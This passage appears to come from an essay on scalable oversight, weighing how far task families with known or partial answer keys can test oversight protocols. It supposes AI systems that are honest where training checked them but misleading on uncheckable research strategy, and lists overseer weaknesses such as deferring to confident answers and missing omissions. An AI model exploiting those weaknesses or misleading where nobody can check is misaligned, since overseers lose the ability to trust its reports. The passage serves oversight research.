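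The objection is right that proofs and programs are unrepresentative in having witnesses, but known answers don't always come with witnesses. The blog posts have known answers and probably few witnesses, and so do many forecasts. A team can use such families to test whether its protocol depends on witnesses.

Partial answer keys extend the range a little further. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that no single specialist can answer, but on which a specialist can rule out an option. A cardiologist might not be able to diagnose a patient but might know that the heart isn't the cause. If each question has K options, and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones, then:

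accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions on which the system chose the option ruled out

With four options and a share of 8%, the estimated accuracy is 76%, although nobody knows any of the right answers. But the assumption is strong. Specialists will tend to rule out the most obviously wrong options, which a capable system also avoids, so the estimate will often be too high.

A better reason to distrust checkable families is that answer keys affect how the system is trained, even though they can't affect the overseer. Developers reward correct answers on tasks where the answers are known, but on uncheckable tasks they can reward only what people approve of. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors on those tasks to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A system could therefore be honest about maths, where training punished its mistakes, but misleading about research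 strategy, where training rewarded whatever sounded good.

Researchers can imitate this as well, by withholding the answer key from training and not just from the overseer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did so in their maths experiment, where they trained the system only on the overseer's verdicts. Held-out families in which the system has learned only from approval should be better evidence about uncheckable tasks than families in which it has learned from correct answers. The imitation is imperfect because the system will usually have seen correct maths in its earlier training.

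Checkable task families seem much more informative about the overseer than about the system. An overseer that defers to confident answers, prefers longer critiques and misses omissions would bring those weaknesses to any task. It is much harder to learn from tasks with known answers how a system behaves where it has never received correct feedback, or where it knows that nobody can check. It is also easier to generalize from failures than from successes. A protocol that can't stop a system from misleading people about a short story probably won't do better with the system's plan for aligning its successor.

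For the hardest research judgments, the answer key may be unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. An answer key from 1880 would probably have marked the aether as real, so an overseer who doubted it would have lost points. Using research that others have since confirmed reduces this risk but favours the questions that were easiest to settle.
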